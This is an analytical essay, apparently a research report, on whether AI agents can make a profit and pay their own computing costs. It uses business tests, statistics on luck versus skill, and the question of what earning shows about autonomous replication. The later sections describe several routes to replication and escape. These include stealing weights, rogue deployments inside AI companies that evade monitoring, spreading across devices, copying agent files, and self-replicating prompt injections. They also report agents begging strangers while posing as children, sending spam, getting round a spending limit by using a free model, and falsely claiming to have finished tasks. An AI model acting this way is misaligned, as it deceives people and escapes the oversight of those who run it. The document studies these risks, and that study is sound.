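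Google tells advertisers that its automated bidding system may need up to 50 conversions, such as purchases or completed forms, to adjust to a new goal. The 15 businesses made 12 sales in total.

A longer test could also reveal problems that would not appear in three days. Customers can dispute a card payment for months afterward, and an advertising company may review a new account and close it. Stripe also normally holds a new seller's first payout for a week or more, so an agent could not have paid bills from its sales before the three-day test ended.

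The date probably both hurt and helped the results. The test began on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. Heavy competition for advertising space may have made clicks more expensive. But the season helped Santa Picked Up, which made a third of all sales and would have few customers in January.

Pion's outside users may produce longer records. Andon Labs wants them to try many more kinds of business than it could run itself, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of neglected businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

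### A day in charge of an app

Bottleneck Labs' two tests gave the agents less money, fewer rules and less reliable equipment. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, the 24-hour test with the iPhone app, in which an agent nicknamed Saul was given $350 and told to grow the business as much as possible. Saul earned nothing, and the number of users rose only from 61 to 66.

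Saul found several things to improve in the app but decided that the app needed customers more. It spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from placing adverts with Apple and Meta. The founder of a patients' group gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, but a check that visitors were human blocked it, so Saul asked the founder to post the message, and the founder agreed.

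Even spending money was difficult. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested for this properly. Saul then tried a second card, but logged in with the wrong email address and found an empty account. Meanwhile, Chrome used up the computer's memory and froze the agent's work for three hours, an eighth of the test.

A person with a phone and a credit card could have dealt with most of these problems in minutes, so the test is weak evidence about Saul's business sense. It is better evidence about whether an agent can work unaided, because an agent without an owner would face the same checks and might not have a working card.

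Saul set the app's price itself. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. Its instruction was to pursue growth, with no mention of profit, which may explain why it gave up its only source of income.

### Seven agents with $300 each

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second test had to choose their own businesses. One, using Qwen 3.8, offered paid reviews of open-source code. Another, using Grok 4.5, rewrote CVs for job seekers. A third, using GPT 5.6 Sol, offered to fix a company's web page within 48 hours. These were reasonable ideas, since people pay for all three services.

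The agents' paid adverts appeared only 76 times, and their websites had only 11 genuine visitors. At Fable's later conversion rate of 1.7%, 11 visitors would produce at least one sale only about 17% of the time. The lack of sales is therefore weak evidence that the services were bad, but much stronger evidence that the agents couldn't attract visitors.

The agents relied mostly on email and together sent 2,797 messages, many of them spam. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok agents early because of the spam. If one message in a thousand had led to a sale, the agents would have made about three sales. Some people received several messages, so there were fewer possible customers than emails. Even so, the result suggests that the agents in Make Me a Million-Bench lost few sales because of its later ban on cold outreach.

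| | Saul's app | Seven agents | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 hours | 72 hours, except for two agents stopped early | 77 hours |
| Starting money per business | $350 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Starting point | A finished app with 61 users | Nothing built | Nothing built |
| Sales | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Money lost, before computing | $99.50 | About $360 | $2,742 |
| Computing | Probably about $350 | About $2,800 | Not published |

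The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench made some sales largely because they paid for adverts that brought in far more visitors. Fable's adverts alone brought in about 647 clicks. Its businesses had more money to spend, and Pion supplied accounts and tools that worked well enough for the agents to buy adverts and take payments. Fable 5.2 is also a newer model than any that Bottleneck Labs named. Because of these differences, the 12 sales don't show how much the models themselves had improved.

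### Trading instead of selling

Some agents have tried trading, which requires no customers. In October and November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. Borrowing makes both gains and losses larger.

After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four had each lost roughly 30% to 63%. Together, the six had lost about $17,000 of their $60,000.

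The result depended heavily on when the contest ended. If it had ended when DeepSeek's account had more than doubled, DeepSeek would have looked like an exceptional trader. About a week later, it had lost most of the gain.

Qwen's profit of about $2,200 was around $130 a day, enough to pay for nearly all the computing that one of Bottleneck Labs' agents used. But Qwen earned that much only because Nof1 had given it $10,000. With $300, the same percentage gain would have brought in about $67, or $4 a day. That might support an agent with a very small computing bill, if it could repeat the result and never had a run like those of the other four models.

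These models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may trade better, but they would have to compete with traders who use the newer models too.

### Money from donors and admirers

Agents can also receive money without selling anything. Since April 2025, the nonprofit Sage has run AI Village, a project in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals in public. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000 in roughly a month.

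That was more than any agent in the business tests took in, but the donors were giving to charity, and the agents couldn't spend the money on themselves. In a later round, the agents opened online shops selling T-shirts and similar goods, and each made a few hundred dollars at most. Many of the donors and customers were probably already following the project, and an unknown agent would not have such an audience.

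A chatbot called Truth Terminal became far richer. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers later sent it units of a joke cryptocurrency that it had promoted, and the price rose until its holdings were worth more than $1 million. None of this was payment for goods or work, so it would not count as revenue for a self-funding agent. The money would still have paid for about 20 years of computing at $133 a day. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and kept control of the money.

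### Agents that must pay to keep running

Some projects make an agent's computing depend on its income. The best known is Automaton, an open-source program that Conway Research published in 2026. An Automaton agent creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its computing from it. If the money runs out, the agent stops. If it does well enough, it can start further agents, according to *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique by the AI safety group COAI Research.

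Conway Research describes Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence. The program has a rule that stops an agent with no money, but this isn't evidence for the claim because the rule doesn't help the agent earn any. COAI Research gives no earnings figures and treats the project mainly as a warning about where such designs could lead. It thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

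An agent can keep running under such a rule without being self-funding. Suppose its creator gives it $50 at first and another $20 later, other agents with the same owner pay it $30, and one outside customer pays it $10. If it spends $100 on computing, it has $10 left and keeps running, but the outside customer has covered only a tenth of its costs.

Cryptocurrency payments usually appear in a public record, so anybody who knows the address of an agent's wallet could check whether its income covers its computing bill. They would have to exclude money from the creator, from related agents and from people speculating on a linked cryptocurrency. They would also need to count the agents that had already stopped. A working program is not enough to support Conway Research's claim without accounts of this kind.

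In a smaller project, an agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. Its website, Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, publishes the project's finances as it goes. A person opened the agent's accounts and supplied a prepaid card. Tally works in a few short sessions a day and relies on text files to remember what it did in earlier ones. Its product is a $39 guide to running an agent the same way.

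At the end of its second day, Tally had spent nothing, sold nothing and attracted 24 visitors. To reach $10,000, it would have to sell 257 guides. At Fable's conversion rate, that would take about 15,000 visitors, or 250 a day.

Covering its computing costs would be much easier. If we assume the sessions cost $1 a day, two sales would pay for all 60 days. Even two sales may be hard to get. On its second day, Tally found another AI agent that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days. Running Unattended reports that the other agent's website still listed its revenue as $0.

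## How much can be read into one profitable agent?

None of the 23 real businesses that agents ran in the 2026 tests made a profit. But many people run agents without publishing their results, and sooner or later one of them will announce a success. A single well-documented profit would prove that an agent can cover its costs. It would be much weaker evidence that agents often do, because if enough agents try, one will probably succeed by luck.

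### What happens when the failures disappear

The classic study of this problem is about mutual funds, which pool many people's money and invest it. Several researchers had found that funds with good results in one year tended to do well in the next, which looked like evidence of skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that the same pattern can appear even when no fund is better than any other, because funds that do badly close and drop out of the data.

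Suppose 100 cautious funds always match the market, while each of 100 risky funds has an equal chance each year of beating it by 20 percentage points or trailing it by 20. Funds that trail the market shut down. About 50 of the risky funds survive the first year, and 25 survive the second. Half of the first year's winners fail in the second year, as chance would predict. But somebody who looks only at the surviving funds will find 25 that beat the market twice in a row and 100 that never beat it, so winners will seem to keep winning.

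Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely repeated the 1992 simulation. They gave 600 simulated funds equal skill and removed the worst 10% each year, which left 393 after four years. When they split the survivors into halves, the better half seemed to stay ahead. When they used eight groups instead, the worst group went on to do better than the groups just above it, because it also contained many risky funds. Real funds didn't show this pattern, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that some of them did perform consistently, at least in the short run. Survivorship bias is therefore a reason to check a good record, but it doesn't prove that the record was due to luck.

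People who run agents also tend to stop the ones that do badly. Bottleneck Labs had an agent run its iPhone app and wrote that it was not impressed enough to keep the agent going beyond 24 hours. If operators stop agents after a bad day and keep them going after a good one, the agents still running months later will have good records even if none has any skill. Many of them may have taken large risks, such as trading with borrowed money.

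Selection can also happen before the public hears about an agent. Fund companies often start new funds privately with their own money and typically open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive (Fama and French, 2010, *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*). Someone could likewise run 20 agents privately and write only about the one that made money.

Formal tests have mostly avoided this bias so far because Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs both published their failures. Private attempts are harder to count. Tally, the agent from Running Unattended, learned of an unsuccessful rival only by coming across the rival's website.

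### How often luck produces a winner

Suppose an agent with no talent for business still has a 5% chance of making a profit, perhaps because a customer with an urgent need happens to find its website. If 15 such agents each start a business, and their results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 15 times, or 46%. The chance that at least one makes a profit is:

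1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

A report that "an AI agent made a profit" would therefore be unsurprising even if none of the 15 had any skill. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a report supports the view that the model is capable. It is the probability of the report if the model is capable and its agents make a profit half the time, divided by the probability if its agents rely on luck.

| Agents launched | Chance of at least one profit, by luck | Chance of at least one profit, with a capable model | Likelihood ratio |
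|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 15 | 54% | Over 99.9% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |

An agent's profit is good evidence that the model is capable if the operator launched only that agent, but a report that at least one of 100 agents succeeded is almost no evidence of this.

Knowing about the failures too can reverse the conclusion. If exactly one of 15 agents made a profit, that result would be about 800 times more probable with a 5% success rate than with a 50% one. It would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that the model usually succeeds.

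### What a run of failures rules out

The 15 failures in Make Me a Million-Bench don't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate were 18%, 15 independent businesses would still all fail about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 18% as the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound. For *n* failures and no successes, the limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the five businesses that each model founded, the limit is about 45%, so no model's results can rule out a success rate of two in five. If all 23 businesses in the three tests were comparable, the limit would fall to about 12%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note for medical researchers, points out that this kind of formula also works for other levels of confidence. With a success rate of 4.5%, for example, there would be an even chance that 15 businesses would all fail.

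Doctors often use a shortcut to estimate the upper limit on the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put this limit at 3 divided by the number of patients, provided there are more than 30. For 15 businesses the shortcut gives 20%, close to the exact limit, but for five it gives 60%, which is much too high.

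The usual error bars on AI test results are worse than either method here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula gives an error of zero when a model fails every task, as if the result were certain. They recommend other methods for small samples, including a Bayesian one that combines the test results with an estimate made beforehand. Their simple version in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 15 failures, the estimated success rate is 1 in 17, or about 6%.

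How much one profit should change somebody's mind depends on how much they already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when an event hasn't happened yet, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". About 3% of people who register on freelance websites reach a modest level of earnings. Suppose somebody thinks this is a fair guide to agents, and gives it as much weight as 100 earlier attempts with three successes. The 15 failures would lower their estimate from 3% to 2.6%, and one profitable business after that would raise it to 3.4%. Under the simpler method, the same profit would nearly double the estimate, from 6% to 11%.

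The length of a test matters too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers to ask how many patients were studied, and for how long, when a study reports no harm. The 18% limit likewise applies only to making a profit within 77 hours under Andon Labs' rules, and more agents might succeed in a year.

### Why 15 businesses are not 15 independent tries

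These calculations assume that the businesses' results are independent, which is unlikely when the same model runs several of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), a study of more than 70 language models, found that a model often repeats itself when answering open-ended questions, and that different models often give similar answers.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of this effect. They point out that any two answers to the same question will have a lot in common, and that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. They still found a good deal of repetition. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and found that the models' answers to creativity tests were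 much more alike (cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a 2026 study of AI and legal judgment).

The businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench overlapped in some ways. Santa Picked Up, Jolly Take and Pine & Crew came from three different models, but their names all suggest Christmas. All 12 sales also came through Google Ads, so high advertising prices that week could have hurt every business at once.

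Andon Labs' figures for each business give a rough correlation of about 0.23 between the losses of businesses with the same model, where 0 would mean that sharing a model made no difference and 1 that it determined the result. The usual correction for groups of five divides the number of businesses by 1 + 4 × 0.23, or about 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about eight independent businesses.

| Equivalent number of independent businesses | Chance of at least one lucky profit at 5% each | Highest success rate compatible with no profits |
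|---|---|---|
| 15, if sharing a model made no difference | 54% | 18% |
| 8, using the estimated correlation | 34% | 31% |
| 3, if every business with the same model had the same result | 14% | 63% |

The estimate of eight is very uncertain, because a correlation of 0.23 among so few businesses could be due to chance. It also leaves out anything that affected all 15 alike, such as the season. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for related test questions gives error bars that are too narrow when the sample is small.

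The overlap makes a lucky winner less likely, but it also means winners may come in groups. If ten copies of one agent sell the same product during the same craze, their ten profits may be little better evidence than one. An operator could reduce this problem by telling each agent to try a different kind of business, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made models' answers more varied.

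### Choosing when to stop counting

An agent's reported profit also depends on when someone reports it. Suppose an agent gains or loses $10 each day with equal probability. It has a 43% chance of being ahead after 30 days, but an 86% chance of being ahead at the end of at least one of those days. An operator who can choose when to publish during that period is therefore twice as likely to have a profit to report as one who committed in advance to day 30.

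The choice of figures can matter just as much. In the same week of May 2026, PYMNTS reported in its headline that Andon Labs had given an AI a café "and Business Boomed", while Landymore's headline described the AI as "Inexorably Driving It Out of Business". PYMNTS emphasised revenue from the first two weeks, but Landymore compared sales with spending over a slightly longer period. Both sets of figures could be correct, but only Landymore's included the spending needed to tell whether the café was making money.

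### One large sale

A group of businesses can make a profit on average even when nearly all of them lose money. The 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost an average of $183. If one of them had made an extra $3,000 sale that cost nothing to fulfil, the average would have been a $17 profit, though the other 14 all lost money. The median business would still have lost at least $130.

An agent could pay its bills for a long time with the income from one large sale, but the sale is a poor guide to what the next agent will earn. A report should therefore give the result for each business, as Andon Labs did, and the size of the largest sale.

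### Customers who come because an AI is in charge

Some people buy from an agent because they are curious about it. Tally's guide would have few buyers if people weren't interested in AI-run businesses. Fading novelty may explain some of the drop in Andon Café's sales after its first two weeks, although ordinary cafés also get visitors who come once to try a new place.

Revenue from novelty can pay an agent's computing bill, but it is a poor guide to what another agent would earn. Reporters may visit the first café run by an AI but are unlikely to visit the hundredth. Repeat customers are better evidence of a sound business than visitors in the opening week. To test how much novelty matters, an operator could also open a second shop without publicity, or mention the AI to only half of a website's visitors, and compare sales.

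### When a person rescues the agent

Subtracting the cost of human help at a market wage may not fully remove that help's effect on an agent's profit. Suppose a person checks an agent's purchases for an hour a week, at a cost of $1,300 a year, and once stops it from giving away $5,000 worth of laptops. If the agent made $3,000 that year before paying for this help, subtracting the wage leaves a profit of $1,700, but without the person it would have lost $2,000.

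If the agent could hire someone to check its work, that person's wage is the right cost to count. If it would have to work alone, its result without human help is a better guide. By that measure, Andon Labs' office agents would probably have done even worse in 2025 than their accounts showed.

### Telling luck from skill

The simplest way to test whether a profit was luck is to repeat the experiment. Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Astra five times in Vending-Bench 2, and the margin of error it reports is small enough that all five runs almost certainly made a large profit. If luck gave each run a 5% chance of a profit, five in a row would happen about three times in ten million, so Astra clearly has some skill at this simulation. But five successes in five tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, by the same reasoning that gives a limit of 45% after five failures.

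A real business is harder to repeat, but testers can check whether early winners keep winning. Suppose 20 agents out of 1,000 have enough skill to make a profit in half of all months, while the other 980 have a 5% chance each month. On average, the results would be:

| Profitable months in a row | Skilled agents | Lucky agents | Share of winners with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
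| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 95% |

After one month, most of the winners are just lucky. After three months, nearly all the remaining winners are skilled, but the test has missed about 17 of the 20 skilled agents, so an agent that fails it may still be capable.

This check works only if each month is a new trial. An agent that happens to find a loyal customer in its first month may profit from that customer for a year. It would be better to have the agent start again with a different business and no existing customers.

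Fama and French criticise such tests because results over a short period are mostly noise, so the early winners are mostly lucky. They instead compared the full records of 3,156 American mutual funds between 1984 and 2006 with 10,000 simulations in which every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. They scored each fund on how far it beat a comparable set of investments, adjusted for how precisely they could measure this. Only 1% of real funds scored above 2.47, almost the same as the 2.45 in the simulations. The real funds did worse at lower ranks, where a fund that beat 90% of the others scored 1.01, compared with 1.30 in the simulations.

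When Fama and French added the funds' fees back, they did find evidence that some managers had skill, but most of those managers didn't have enough to cover the fees. An agent could likewise have real skill at selling and still not earn enough to pay for its computing.

Good fund managers are also hard to pick out. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, a summary of the research, notes that lucky bad managers end up at the top alongside skilled ones. Fama and French expected even the top 3% of funds to do only about as well in future as cheap index funds.

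Their method may be too strict. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) showed that it can miss skill even when some funds have large real advantages, while a rival method often finds skill where there is none. An investor who overlooks a good fund loses little, because a cheap alternative is available. Overlooking a capable agent in a test for dangerous abilities could be more serious.

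### What a report of a profitable agent should include

A report needs to give the following facts before its profit can count as more than an anecdote:

- **The number of attempts.** How many agents did the operator start, including private trials, and what happened to each?
- **The dates.** When did the test begin and end, and did the operator choose the end date beforehand?
- **The full accounts.** What were the revenue, refunds and costs, including computing?
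- **The spread of results.** How did each business do, and how much of the revenue came from the largest sale?
- **The customers.** How did they find the business, how many came back, and did they know the operator or that an AI was in charge?
- **The starting position.** What money, accounts, equipment and audience did the agent receive?
- **Human help.** What did people do, how long did it take, and what would have happened without them?
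- **Changes during the test.** Did the operator switch models, rewrite the instructions or add new tools?
- **Repetition.** Did the same agent make a profit again after a fresh start?

By this standard, Make Me a Million-Bench is fairly well documented, although the cost of computing and the amount of human work are missing.

Tally's fixed deadline and public log make it hard for Running Unattended to choose a flattering date. If Tally did reach its target, the main uncertainties would be how many similar agents had failed unnoticed and how many customers bought out of curiosity about an AI with a shop. A second run with an ordinary product and no public log would help show how much curiosity mattered.

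## What would a profit show about the ability to replicate?

A well-documented record of repeated profits would show that an agent could pay for a copy of itself, but not that it could make the copy or keep it running. Another agent might replicate without earning anything, because there are ways to get computing without paying for it. Profit is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for autonomous replication. It is still evidence of the ability to replicate, because running a business and surviving without an owner require some of the same skills.

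### Why a profitable agent may be unable to replicate

An agent's income usually passes through accounts that someone else controls. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench used bank and payment accounts that came with Andon Labs' software. If an agent had made $10,000, Andon Labs could presumably have kept the money and closed the account the same day.

Other companies have similar power over an agent. For example, an agent might clear $500 a month by translating documents through an online marketplace. The marketplace could stop that income by closing the seller's account, however good the translations were, and so could any other company the agent relies on.

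Money would solve some of these problems. With $500 a month, the agent could rent a second server from a different company, or pay someone $100 a month to hold an account for it. But companies don't sell the weights of their best closed models, and an agent with money would face the same access controls as one without. Wiblin (2026) says in a video about METR's research inside AI companies that Anthropic and OpenAI both require two people to approve any access to the weights.

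The earning tests also never require an agent to copy itself. The lead agent in Make Me a Million-Bench could start other agents to help, but it had Andon Labs' permission and used software that Andon Labs could switch off. If an owner liked an agent's profits and started a hundred more like it, that wouldn't be autonomous replication either, since the owner could still stop them all.

### Why an agent might replicate without a profit

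An agent might steal computing, receive it from sympathisers or pay for it with the proceeds of crime.

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that beg strangers for $20 and warn that they will otherwise be shut down, sometimes while pretending to be children. An agent could pay a hosting company with such gifts, even though they aren't revenue. Twenty dollars would pay for nine days of computing at the $2.22 a day that GPT-6 Astra cost in Vending-Bench 2, or for less than four hours at the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs' agents cost.

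Agents can also find free computing. Wiblin describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model for a task, but the account for that model had run out of credit. Claude searched the internet for somebody offering a free model and used that instead. It was only trying to finish its task, but it got around a lack of money without earning any.

Anthropic has studied a route to self-replication that would need no income. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small AI models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices, such as TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman estimated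 that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central off switch.

Some security specialists were unconvinced. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines didn't require a login. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly raised a similar objection to replication tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. He thought the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

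These are good reasons to doubt that such replication is imminent, but they don't make profit more necessary for replication, because the obstacles the critics cite are passwords and monitoring. If models learned to overcome those, a test of business skill would not detect it.

An agent doesn't need an income to replicate, but an income would make it easier for a capable agent to go unnoticed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that a large model needs so much computing power that its covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Replicating without paying for computing power is therefore most practical for small models, which are also the least capable. An agent that pays its bills could run a larger model and would give its hosting company less reason to investigate.

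Hintze also showed that the ability to replicate has little to do with the ability to earn money. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which must then reproduce the program so that the cycle can start again. Five of the nine succeeded, and their copies made working copies in turn. These tiny models have learned only their own code, so they could not run a shop, but they can replicate in a protected environment that supplies all their computing.

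### What direct tests of replication have found

UK AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to test the abilities that replication requires. It has 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks and uses simulated versions of outside services where possible. The table gives an example from each of its four areas, with UK AISI's findings at the time.

| Area | Example of a task | How the models did in 2025 |
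|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model | Copy weights out of a protected system | Struggled against realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account | Handled websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but failed the identity check |
| Running on new machines | Start a copy that can start another copy | Struggled |
| Staying there | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled |

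The best of the seven models had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine groups. This standard is lenient, since a model with only a 7% chance on each try would have a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Allowing ten tries is reasonable if failure has no consequences, but a real company might close an agent's account after the first failure.

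The identity check was the clearest barrier to making money. Some models persuaded simulated people to give them money, but none could pass the identity check that a bank or payment firm might require. UK AISI concluded that the models would face serious barriers to using ordinary financial services without "human enablers", though it expected better image generation to help later models pass the check.

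The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute had seen no model try to replicate without being prompted. All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence of the trend than of what current models can do.

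Getting money was one of the things the models did best in RepliBench, but they did it by persuading a simulated person to hand it over, which is much easier than running a business. The best models of 2026 still couldn't make a profit from any of the 23 real businesses in public tests. A real earning test is therefore a useful check on the easiest part of RepliBench, but it can't replace the tasks that involve making copies and keeping them running.

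UK AISI cautions that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. If a model had a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, and the chances were independent, it would get through all four in a row only 13% of the time.

A low score can also mislead. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refused to continue once they noticed that they were in a simulation. A model may also fail a task that a real agent could avoid. An agent wouldn't need to steal weights if it could download an open-weight model, or to pass an identity check if a person lent it an account.

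### Agents inside four AI companies

An agent working inside an AI company already has resources that an outside agent would have to buy. In February and March 2026, METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, studied whether such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes its Frontier Risk Report, the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its findings may understate what agents could do by late 2026.

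METR had a fairly ordinary motive in mind, which was getting more computing power to complete a task. Companies limit how much an agent can use, and Wiblin explains that an agent trained to complete its tasks by almost any means has a reason to look for more. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

Agents with these abilities were not necessarily good at business. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, and earned nothing in four attempts. The same model finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $10,937. Its success in that simulation poorly predicted what it could earn on the real internet. Its failure to earn would also have been weak evidence about whether models of its generation could start a small rogue deployment.

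This is the best evidence that replication may not require a profit, but a rogue deployment inside a company uses that company's computers, so it doesn't show that the agents could survive elsewhere. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, thought a model working against the company would be caught within days or, at most, weeks.

The two kinds of failure may have a common cause. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Choosing a business and staying hidden both require a good deal of strategic judgment. If a future model became much better at making money, that would be a reason to check whether it had also become better at hiding.

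### Copying an agent's files instead of its model

An agent that rents its model can copy itself without moving any weights. *Personality self-replicators*, the post that pointed out how small an OpenClaw agent's text files are, gives a harmless example. An owner tells an agent to copy itself onto a rented server while the owner sleeps, and by morning there are two agents with the same personality and much the same aims. This becomes dangerous if the copies run where no person can stop them, or if their owner isn't paying attention.

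This route avoids the hard task of stealing weights, so it may become practical sooner. An earning test is also more relevant to it, because each copy needs a server and a supply of model responses. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that agents would need to raise money once they had used up free plans and their owners' accounts. A profit is therefore more informative about this kind of replication than about replication by a small model that runs on other people's devices.

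One objection is that the copies would all depend on a model they don't possess. If the model's developer could recognise their requests, it could disable every copy at once. The agents might switch to another provider, but *Personality self-replicators* noted in early 2026 that only the most advanced models could work as long-running agents, which left few alternatives. This objection has since weakened, because GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, ran the simulated vending business for a year and finished with an average of $8,314.

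However, an agent that switched to a weaker model would lose skill. Its text files record its personality, instructions and history, but its skill comes mostly from the model. If an agent made its profit with GPT-6 Astra, a copy running on a weaker model might lose money at the same business. A test with one model would be weak evidence of whether the agent could still cover its expenses after losing access to that model.

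It is also unclear how much of this has happened. Early accounts of OpenClaw agents mixed real agent behaviour with people's jokes and fakes. A project called Moltbunker promised to let agents copy themselves across a network with no central gatekeeper, but *Personality self-replicators* describes it as a likely cryptocurrency scam. The post also says nobody had yet properly measured how reliable such agents were on long tasks.

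Even if such agents did spread, the post predicts that they would do less harm than a powerful model that had escaped with its weights. It compares them to computer viruses, which waste people's money and time and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. Viruses can still be very hard to get rid of. Police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to stop a malicious program called Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again.

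Copies of text files can also change more easily than copies of weights. Hintze argues that models that replicate by copying their weights exactly can't evolve, because exact copies introduce no variation. But an agent can add a line to its own files at any time, and its copies will inherit the change. An early test is therefore a less reliable guide to later copies, because the copies that last may differ from the one tested.

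Text can even spread without a copy of the whole agent. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found malicious instructions that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. Instructions that spread this way would need no income, because the owners of the affected agents would pay for the computing.

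### Which abilities earning does test

To make a profit over a long period, an agent has to remember what it has ordered, pay its bills and keep working towards the same goal for months. An agent running copies of itself would have to do much the same with servers and passwords. The agent at Andon Café lost track of earlier orders and repeated them, which wasted some money. An agent without an owner could lose its server if it lost track of its hosting bill. A year in Vending-Bench 2 is therefore relevant evidence. It is also much longer than the test proposed in *Personality self-replicators*, which requires an agent to keep itself running for a week.

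Earning also requires an agent to deal with strangers. Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul, for example, got the founder of a patients' forum to post a message for it. An agent without an owner might similarly need to persuade people to open accounts for it. But Saul was asking for a small, legitimate favour. Customers and suppliers also usually want a deal to go ahead, whereas a company investigating a hidden agent wants to catch it, so skill at bargaining over soft drinks is weak evidence that an agent could deceive an investigator.

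An agent can make many mistakes while running a business and still recover. Andon Market's agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to Wiblin. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days. The shop could reopen, but a hidden agent might not recover from a mistake that exposed it. If it had a 1% chance of making such a mistake each day, it would have only about a 40% chance of staying hidden for 90 days.

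Recovery is also harder when feedback is slow. Wiblin says agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly see whether each worked. A programmer can run tests and find out in seconds whether code works, but a shopkeeper may wait days for a sale and still not know why the customer bought. An agent that repeatedly made money under these conditions would show a kind of judgment that tests on software tasks mostly don't measure.

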